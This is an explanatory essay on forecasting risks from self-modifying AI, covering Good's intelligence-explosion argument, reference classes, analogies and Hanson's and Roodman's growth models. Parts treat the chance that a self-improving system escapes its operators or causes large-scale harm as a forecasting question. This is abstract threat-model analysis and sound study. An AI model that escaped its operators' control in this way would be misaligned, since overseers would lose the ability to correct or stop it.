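# Reference classes and historical analogies for forecasting risks from self-modifying AI systems

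## What is being forecast and what a reference class is

A self-modifying AI system is one that changes its own code, tools or training, or builds its own successor. Since the 1960s, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether such systems could improve themselves repeatedly, faster than people could follow, and what would happen to people if they did. No AI system has yet redesigned itself from top to bottom without human help, so nobody can count how often the attempt ends badly. Forecasters instead use past cases from other areas, such as economic growth, software, living species, natural hazards and nuclear weapons. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the current one and uses to estimate how often an outcome occurs. Some forecasters begin every estimate with a reference class, while others hold that self-modifying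 AI doesn't have one.

### Three things that go by the name of self-modification

The oldest form of self-modification is a program that rewrites its own instructions. Computers store instructions in the same kind of memory as data, so a running program can overwrite parts of itself, and programmers have long used this for ordinary purposes. A more ambitious program would search for better versions of its code and switch to them. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), gives the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" as a theoretical example, and nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote.

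An AI agent can also edit its own tools while its trained model stays fixed. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, including standing instructions, stored notes, search functions and scripts for running code. The agent can rewrite all of that software and do better on its next task without changing the weights, but the model's abilities probably limit how far the gains can go.

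Another kind of self-modifying system trains or designs its successor, so the improvement goes into a new model. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term recursive self-improvement for a system that does this with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," the company writes, although Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, describes the process as a current AI producing a better child, which produces its own child, and so on. He notes that somebody has to decide what "better" means, and if each generation may revise the definition, later generations could differ a great deal from the early ones. He thinks the difficulty of defining "better" also makes the process hard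 to start.

Most of the alarm concerns this last activity, and three terms describe what it might lead to. Recursive self-improvement is a repeated loop in which each AI system designs and develops a better successor. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, escalating rise in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement. A forecaster has to distinguish them because the loop could run for years with small gains each time, or with gains that depend on a steady supply of new chips.

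### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), but he left several premises unstated. Chalmers later supplied most of them. With those premises included, the argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. (Definition.)
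2. People will build such a machine. (Empirical claim.)
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (True from the meaning of the words.)
4. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. (Inference.)
5. Each new machine can in turn design one that is better by a similar margin. (Empirical claim.)
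6. The machines will use this ability, and neither accident nor policy will stop them. (Empirical claim.)
7. The generations will follow one another quickly, and for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. (Empirical claim.)
8. There will be an intelligence explosion. (Conclusion.)

The past can inform all four empirical claims, though not equally well. For the claim that people will build an ultraintelligent machine, the most obvious record is earlier predictions. Chalmers notes that Good expected such a machine by 2000. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 essay, but later dropped that estimate. Chalmers concedes that the field has a long history of optimistic forecasts and disappointments. However, missed dates are much stronger evidence against the forecasters' timing than against the claim itself, which sets no date.

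Chalmers regards the claim about similar margins, which he calls the proportionality thesis, as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also describes how it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains never stop, but their combined effect is only about 21%. By contrast, Yudkowsky's 1996 essay imagined AI researchers who double computing speed in two years, then, running twice as fast, double it again in one year, then in six months. Those intervals add up to four years, by which time the number of doublings is limited only by physics. The total gain stays small if each gain shrinks as in Chalmers's example, however quickly the generations follow one another. When the gains hold steady,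 the total keeps growing, and the length of the intervals determines how soon it becomes enormous.

Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do each year rises in proportion to their capability. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate of capability rises over time with no outside help. If r is exactly 1, that rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls. The premise is therefore partly an empirical question about the value of r, which researchers can estimate for other technologies.

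The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the record of other technologies counts against Good's loop. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't settle whether Good's loop would slow down. Researchers in these other fields did not become more numerous or more able each time they made a discovery, whereas in Good's loop they would. The loop would slow down only if the difficulty of research rose faster than the researchers' ability.

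Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as things that could interrupt the process, and the history of other dangerous technologies bears on the last two. The claim about speed is the easiest to leave vague. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one doubling every two years takes twenty. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. All three cases involve open-ended growth, but a government would prepare for them very differently. Less dramatic versions also deserve their own probability. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad's kind of criticism, treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but defends the idea that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

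Good's conclusion is about capability. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion. A risk forecast therefore needs at least two probabilities, one that the explosion happens and one that it does serious harm if it happens. The best comparison cases for the two may have nothing in common.

### The curriculum team

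Introductions to forecasting from past cases usually start with a textbook project that the psychologist Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgement and decision-making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

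He then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, about other teams that had started from nothing. Fox recalled where those teams had stood at the same stage and said that about 40% of them had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all of this when he wrote down his own estimate, which had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

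The team's first estimate was an inside view, a forecast based on the details and causes of the particular case, in this case the chapters already written, the pace so far, and the plan for the rest. Fox's answer gave an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. The 40% is a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class in which the outcome occurred.

A forecaster can use a base rate as a prior, the probability held before considering evidence specific to the case. Kahneman's example is guessing a woman's height knowing only that she lives in New York. The best guess is the average for women in the city, and it should go up if we learn that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team. Likewise, in the textbook case, Fox's record gave a 60% chance of finishing, or odds of three to two. If below-average teams had been twice as common among the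 failures as among the successes, the odds for a below-average team would halve to three to four, and its chance of finishing would drop to about 43%.

Kahneman warns against making too much of the ending. He calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast "surely a fluke", and Fox's survey relied on his memory of an unstated number of teams. Even that rough record could show that the team's own estimate was far outside the right range.

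### Flyvbjerg's three steps

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, turned this lesson into a routine for large construction projects, and the British transport ministry and Treasury adopted it in 2004. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, divides the work into three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough that its members really resemble the new project.
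2. Establish from reliable records how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The reference class for roads held 172 completed projects. In 80% of them, the final cost exceeded the estimate by no more than 32%. A ministry that expects to spend £100 million on a motorway, and will accept a one-in-five chance of going over budget, should therefore set aside £132 million. This calculation uses no information about the soil, the contractor or the route. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller margin only if managers have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects.

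A forecaster can count the cases in a reference class, such as those 172 roads, and base the forecast on the count. An analogy is an inference from one or a few past cases that relies on a shared mechanism rather than a frequency. Chalmers uses one to argue that people will build human-level AI. He reasons that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is only as strong as the resemblance between evolution and engineering, and a critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck. Its single case is also subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people could observe or record only some of the cases. On a planet where intelligence never evolved, nobody would be around to note the failure. More data could improve the forecast about roads, but the analogy would benefit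 more from a better understanding of how evolution produced intelligence.

### How well base rates work where forecasters can check them

There is plenty of evidence from construction, but most of it concerns how inaccurate ordinary forecasts are. Flyvbjerg reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over seventy years. None of the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues reviewed had used a reference class. Forecasts could therefore improve a great deal, but these figures don't measure how much reference classes would improve them. Flyvbjerg attributes the overruns both to honest optimism and to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval. He expects the method to be adopted where the mistakes are honest, because promoters who profit from a low estimate have little reason to use it unless someone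 penalises them for inaccurate forecasts.

He describes a small experiment that comes closer to a direct test. New college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and its average expectation was 20% lower, though still too high. The students already knew the scores, so the questions only brought the comparison to mind.

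Forecasting tournaments offer a better test, since the answer to every question arrives on a known date. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran a team in a series of contests that the American intelligence community sponsored. One question from a later contest was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between June and September 2019. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) compares two replies. One forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017.

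Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, gave some forecasters less than an hour of training, in which choosing comparison classes was one of the main lessons. Over four years, the trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than a control group, as measured by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. But the training also taught people to revise their estimates and watch for common biases, so the gain can't be credited to base rates alone. Trained forecasters who reported using comparison classes more often did better than the rest, but Karvetski and colleagues call this finding "far from decisive" because it relied on people's recollection of their own reasoning. They instead trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations, and found that the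 best forecasters used more of them. Those forecasters were also more willing to weigh conflicting views, so it remains unclear how much of their skill came from base rates.

The outside view is therefore a sensible default for ordinary questions, but forecasts about self-modifying AI lack two advantages that the road and tournament forecasts had. The first is a stock of completed cases. There were 172 roads and hundreds of tournament questions, but no AI system has yet fully redesigned itself. Novel projects can still form a reference class if enough of them have been completed. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants, whose construction cost more than twice the initial estimates. Flyvbjerg accepts that when a technology has no easily found precedents, choosing the class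 is harder and the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record.

The other advantage is quick feedback. Tournament questions closed after several weeks to about a year, so forecasters who relied on poor comparisons soon saw it in their scores. By contrast, two people might give an intelligence explosion before 2035 probabilities of 1% and 5%. If 2035 arrives without one, both will look right, and the result will barely favour either of them, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 99% and 95%.

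## Stating the question and choosing comparison cases

Forecasters won't find a historical record they can use to answer "How risky is self-modifying AI?" because the question combines three others. The speed question is whether self-modification makes AI improve at a growing rate, the control question is whether the system escapes its operators or harms people in some other way, and the damage question is how large the harm would be.

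A good precedent for speed, control or damage can be worthless for the other two. The history of economic growth is relevant to speed because growth has at times become much faster. But nobody has ever had control of an economy and then lost that control, so the same history is poor evidence about control. A plant or animal introduced to a new continent can spread beyond anyone's ability to stop it without becoming more intelligent, so it is a possible precedent for control and damage, but not for speed. Death tolls from past epidemics could help only with damage.

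In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat the question of whether AI will transform society as prior to whether it will help or harm people, and they think public debate tends to skip it. That order makes sense for a debate about the distant future, but a risk forecast that rules out acceleration must still estimate harm, because an AI system could do harm without it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that self-sustaining acceleration has a 20% chance of happening by some date, and that the chance of a serious loss of control is 10% with acceleration and 2% without it. The total chance of losing control is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 3.6%. Proof that acceleration was impossible would lower the total only to 2%.

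Each question also needs a date and a threshold. "Escapes control" could mean that an agent ignores one instruction, which happens all the time, or that nobody can switch a system off, which has a very different base rate. For questions about speed, an industry that progressed faster because it doubled its research staff is not a precedent for self-sustaining acceleration.

### One system in several classes

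An AI agent that writes most of the code for its successor belongs to at least four reference classes, and a forecaster would consult different records for each.

| Reference class | Why the agent belongs to it | What a forecaster would count | Question it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | Engineers designed it and a company sells it | Inventions that went on to cause mass deaths | Control, damage |
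| Software | It consists largely of code that runs on computers | Programs that acted against their operators' wishes | Control |
| New species | It could copy itself and adapt to its surroundings | Introduced species that spread and did lasting harm | Control, damage |
| Growth transitions | It does work that produces new technology | Periods when economic growth rose sharply | Speed |

A forecaster who compares self-modifying AI to past inventions will probably estimate a low risk, since most inventions have killed nobody. The estimate will be much higher if the forecaster instead compares it to the arrival of *Homo sapiens* as a new species and looks at what happened to other large animals.

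Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any single thing has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ from one class to the next. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with the philosopher Bolinger's version of a rodeo example. A thousand people attended and only ten paid, so a random attendee has a 99% chance of not having paid. Ten attendees were Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid, so the chance for a Scout is 10%. Three were Canadians, and two of them paid, so the chance for a Canadian is 33%. Alfred, the only Canadian Scout, belongs to all three classes, and each gives a different chance that he didn't pay.

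The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for such cases, which is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The rule favours Scouts over attendees in general, but it can't choose between Scouts and Canadians, because neither group contains the other and Alfred is the only person in both. Many philosophers, following Reichenbach, conclude that no inference is possible. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* disputes this and argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often available. The rodeo case can be solved because nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. This solution depends on exact counts, which nobody has for the overlap between "software" and "new species".

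Reichenbach's rule is also hard to apply to self-modifying AI. The narrowest class, AI systems that have fully redesigned themselves, is empty. A forecaster who widens the class until its statistics are reliable will end up with something like "software", and most software does nothing resembling designing a successor.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency, including accounts that treat it as a degree of belief. Some versions avoid the problem, but in his view they put so few limits on what a person may believe that they no longer explain why anyone should act on probabilities. Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional. The probability that Alfred sneaked in given that he is a Scout and the probability given that he is Canadian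 are then different numbers, and both can be correct. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which number to act on, but it does give forecasters a reason to state the reference class whenever they state a probability.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes thousands of similar predictions. Suppose two hospital models fit past records equally well, but one gives a group of 500 patients an average readmission chance of 40% and the other gives them 10%. The hospital can treat those patients as a reference class and count how many are readmitted. If 60 are, or 12%, the model that gave 40% is wrong about that group and the hospital can correct it. They also say that this doesn't solve the problem for a prediction about one individual. A forecast about the first AI system to redesign itself has the same limitation, because there will be no group of similar cases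 to check it against.

### Reference class tennis

When people each favour a different reference class, their discussion can easily end without progress. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". He made the complaint in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had compared advanced AI with Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky pointed out that other people were just as sure of other comparisons. The economist Robin Hanson preferred the farming and industrial revolutions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred technologies that improve exponentially, such as computer chips.

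Yudkowsky objects partly because he thinks people cite a reference class to end the argument. His stronger objection is that the record of a class may not apply to a new case that differs from every member more than the members differ from one another. Google Maps and the review site Yelp, for example, have far more in common with each other than either has with an AI that can design other AIs.

Hanson defends the outside view because new theories are easy to invent and hard to check. For something nobody has observed, he would rather rely on patterns that have held up in many familiar cases than on a new account of how AI will behave. Others replied to Yudkowsky that refusing to choose a class still puts AI in one, the class of things people predict better from details than from precedent. Forecasts from details also have a track record, which includes the forecast by Kahneman's curriculum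 team. Yudkowsky's definition of reference class tennis also makes the accusation hard to answer, because it excludes anyone who uses a reference class well.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term. He had heard it applied to extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He thought only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Forecasting research supports comparison with past cases, and Kokotajlo objected to people treating it as support for the other methods too. He also quoted someone who argued that any attempt to understand advanced AI takeoff must use the outside view because nobody has seen one happen. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much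 better if there were many past takeoffs to learn from. He asked people to name the method they were using, to keep "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases, and to call weaker comparisons analogies.

A critical reviewer agreed with much of this advice but thought misuse was a poor reason to give up a useful distinction. The reviewer also remembered the slogan making conversations worse. Another reader kept both terms, using "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his proposal, saying that other people had found it helpful, and suggested a poll. Both sides relied on anecdotes about conversations. In a written forecast, the advice is easy to follow because naming the method takes only a few words.

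Disagreement between classes can also be useful. If inventions, software and new species all implied a 1% to 3% chance of serious harm, the choice between them would hardly matter. If they implied 0.1%, 2% and 30%, the choice would determine almost the whole forecast, and readers ought to know that. A wide spread can also help forecasters decide what to investigate next, such as whether AI shares the features that made some new species destructive. A narrow spread can be falsely reassuring, because all the classes may omit the same important feature.

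### Rival readings of the history of technology

Many people choose a reference class because of what they already believe about history. Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the camps disagree mainly about how technology has developed and will develop, and that expertise in today's AI can't settle the disagreement.

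Their clearest example is the quarrel between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data for one of Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is rapid at first and then levels off, but he thinks new technologies keep replacing old ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole will level off too.

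It is hard to tell from past data whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve, because the two look nearly identical until a technology is well on its way to its limit. In the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. It is at 99% of its original value when the technology is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when the technology is at 10%.

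Neither shape has been reliable when treated as a universal law. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and still rising.

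Fisher and Severini conclude that the underlying questions don't have answers that science could prove. That seems too strong for the speed question, because researchers can measure how much faster AI research goes when AI systems improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a first attempt with public data. But Fisher and Severini are right that a forecast can look technical while depending mostly on an unstated view of history.

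### When a similarity supports an inference

Few cases closely resemble self-modifying AI, so most comparisons with it will be analogies, and some analogies are much stronger than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes a weak one from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. A stronger one comes from the pharmacologist Schaumann, who in 1934 was testing compounds similar in structure to morphine. One of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

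The philosopher Mary Hesse called the similarities between two cases horizontal relations, and the connections within each case, such as one feature causing another, vertical relations. Reid had many horizontal relations but little reason to think that a moon or a daily rotation produces life. Schaumann had fewer, but a drug's chemical structure does affect what it does in the body.

Psychologists describe a similar process. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, use "candidate inference" for a conclusion reached by filling in the structure that two cases share. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that such conclusions may be false and need checking. No formula can do the checking. The philosopher John Norton rejects a universal logic of analogy, and Bartha (2020) agrees, although he has developed a detailed model of analogy himself. The following checklist is therefore a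 set of questions to answer in writing, not a scoring system.

1. What caused the outcome in the past case, and would the same cause operate in a self-modifying AI system? If nobody can name the cause, the comparison is like Reid's.
2. Did someone choose the cases without regard to how they turned out? A list of famous breakthroughs will include the telegraph and the laser, and may leave out computers and mobile phones, which spread more gradually. It will make technology look more abrupt than it is.
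3. How many of the cases are independent? Ten computer worms that exploit the same flaw in the same operating system are closer to one case than to ten.
4. In which direction does each difference push the forecast? A long list of differences doesn't refute an analogy until someone explains why they matter.

British courts have long dealt with the last question. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer was liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. One reason was that the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. Another court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. But the principle didn't cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The crane case differed from the ginger beer case in many ways, and the court relied on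 the difference that affected the reason for the original ruling.

### An experiment with structured analogies

There is some evidence that handling analogies carefully makes forecasts more accurate. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict people's decisions in eight conflicts. Some experts used only their judgement. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how closely each resembled the current one, and matched each past outcome to a possible outcome of the current one. An administrator, not the expert, then derived the forecast from those answers.

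Experts who used structured analogies made correct forecasts 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other people did not improve accuracy.

The 32% is a low baseline. Green's companion study, *The Ombudsman*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, again about eight real conflicts, and found that the experts did little better than the novices. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time, according to innovations report, a science news site that carried the press release. The experts were also no more accurate when they were confident. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and 35 low-confidence ones 41%.

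Structured analogies still produced more wrong answers than right ones. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, they were right 45% of the time, while role-playing exercises, in which people acted out the conflict, were right 62% of the time. Experienced experts may have reached 60% because of the method, or because conflicts with several obvious precedents are easier to predict.

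Forecasting by analogy was easier in the experiment than it will be for self-modifying AI, because the forecasters chose from a short list of possible decisions and history is full of wars and labour disputes. The experiment's procedure transfers best. A forecaster can write down the analogies and similarity ratings before thinking about the answer, then have someone else turn them into a forecast. This makes it harder to pick analogies that support a conclusion already reached.

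### A class that takes in almost every technology

Some writers define recursive self-improvement so broadly that it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this definition could apply to "almost any technology since the dawn of humanity". Blacksmiths used iron tools to make better iron tools, and engineers use computers to design computer chips.

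Almost every technology has helped to improve itself, and a careless forecaster could use this class to support opposite conclusions. One is that AI won't escape its makers' control, because no earlier technology has. The other is that AI progress will speed up, because progress has sped up enormously since the Stone Age. The first argument is about single technologies and the second is about the whole economy, which is one reason to state the question before choosing the class. Applying the checklist reveals other problems with the class.

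The mechanism is only partly the same. In all these cases, better technology helps people improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues report that this effect has been too weak to produce self-sustaining acceleration in industries from farming to semiconductors. But this evidence, like Thorstad's drug figures, comes from industries in which the technology only assisted human researchers.

The choice of cases is also biased in two directions. Anyone who lists examples from memory will mostly name technologies that kept improving and forget the ones that stalled, which makes acceleration look more common than it was. The list also understates the risk of harm, because nobody would be compiling it if an earlier technology had destroyed civilisation.

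The cases are also not independent, because steam engines, machine tools, railways and electric motors developed in the same few industrial economies and relied on one another. All of them depended on human researchers, so we couldn't use even a hundred such cases to test what happens when the technology does the research.

One remaining difference is that a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model at once, which it can't do with a skilled engineer. This raises the chance of acceleration. AI developers' dependence on advanced chips from a handful of factories lowers that chance, because it is a tighter constraint than most industries have faced. An AI agent, unlike a steam engine, can also act over computer networks without anyone operating it, so the fact that steam engines stayed under human control is hardly evidence that AI agents will.

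This reference class supports only a modest conclusion about speed, which is that a technology can contribute to its own improvement for centuries without self-sustaining acceleration. It provides no usable figure for control or damage. A forecaster could learn more by keeping only cases where a technology took over much of the work of improving itself, but very few technologies meet that condition, and most of those that come close are computer programs.

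## Past growth surges and the evolution of human intelligence

The world economy now doubles about every twenty years. In the Stone Age, a doubling may have taken more than two hundred thousand years. Forecasters who expect self-modifying AI to improve faster and faster often cite that speed-up, or the evolution of humans from apes, as a sign of what is possible. Those who expect slow change cite the decades factories took to use electricity well.

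### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes economic history as a series of growth modes. Output grows exponentially within each mode, so its doubling time stays the same until a faster mode takes over. Hanson fitted a curve of this kind to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred ancient output from population estimates.

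| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson includes brain growth, which isn't an economic mode, only as a rough forerunner. The figures for industry look odd because output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. He models the change from farming to industry as very gradual, so in his curve industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020 and growth is still accelerating.

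He then extrapolates to a next mode:

1. Assume that the next mode will be faster than industry by one of the factors in the last column.
2. Divide 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by those factors. The new doubling time comes out between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.
3. Assume that the next mode will arrive once the economy has grown as much under industry as it did under an earlier mode. Depending on the earlier mode and the way of counting growth, the date falls anywhere between 1976 and 2120.

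Hanson concludes that a new growth mode could well appear within a century. In his illustration, it first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He suggests that faster modes may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, and mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible next mode.

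Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time looks precise mainly because of the curve he chose. He also fitted a simpler curve, a sum of four exponentials, which missed the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 1.7% for the curve in the table. The simpler curve puts the next doubling time anywhere between about eighteen days and four years. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, he had revised the abstract to say that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

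Hanson tested both curves by refitting them to data from before 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. The simpler curve predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred curve, which produced the most dramatic forecast, predicted 22-fold. More recent growth doesn't support that curve either. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson wrote that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, but the next doubling took nineteen years, from 2000 to 2019.

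Hanson's model suggests looking for a new growth mode before it affects the whole economy. It should exist on a small scale first, as farming did for several thousand years, and already be growing at close to its eventual speed. Hanson notes that fast-growing processes are common and almost always slow down as they run up against the size of the economy around them. If the AI industry slows in that way as it grows, it was an ordinary boom, and past growth modes were the wrong precedent for it.

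### Roodman's accelerating curve

David Roodman, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses much the same history without dividing it into modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assumes that growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, his model is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

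where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and output grows exponentially. If *B* is above zero, every doubling comes sooner than the one before, and output reaches infinity on a finite date. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Starting from the nineteen years of the latest doubling, the following ones would take about thirteen years, nine years, six years and so on. Added together, they come to about 41 years, which puts infinite output around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, because the economy has lately grown more slowly than the model expects for its size.

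He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite, but he thinks it might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. When he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity wears down, the simulated economy began to explode and then fell to zero.

The case for the model rests on a feedback loop. A larger population has more inventors, everyone can use what they invent, and for most of history the extra output fed more people. This loop weakened when richer societies began having fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that the biological limit might not apply if machines could replace human labour. An AI company could spend its income on more chips and run more AI researchers on them, which would restore the loop.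 This analogy is the best reason to consult economic history about self-modifying AI, and it would hold even if most of the ancient figures were wrong.

The curve has a poor forecasting record. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar one to world population in 1960 and predicted that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but it was growing by only about 1% a year when Roodman wrote. Roodman's median date for the explosion was 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019. When he fitted the model to income per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC.

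Growth since the middle of the twentieth century is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Roodman's model. A reader's comment on *Hyperbolic growth* uses De Long's figures to show that world output has doubled about four times since 1955, while its growth rate has fallen by almost half. With *B* at 0.55, four doublings should have raised the growth rate more than fourfold. Roodman acknowledges that growth has fallen short of the model since 1960. His estimate that the chance of no explosion is about 1 in 10^69 assumes that the model is correct, so given this shortfall it can't be a serious probability. If world output takes another twenty years to double, rather than thirteen or fewer, the case for using his curve will weaken further.

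### How little is known about ancient growth

Hanson and Roodman both depend on estimates of output from long before anyone kept accounts. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources of such figures. A classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer supported continuous acceleration, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, its figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

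Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. It could just as well have been a one-off change. If so, a forecaster has one well-documented surge to work with, and much weaker evidence of another when farming began.

Roodman tested his results against errors in the ancient data by raising or lowering all the estimates, changing the oldest ones most. The median explosion date moved by only three or four years. This is reassuring about errors that all run in the same direction, but the test doesn't address the possibility that the compilers guessed ancient populations from their own theories of population growth, in which case a model fitted to their figures may simply reproduce those theories.

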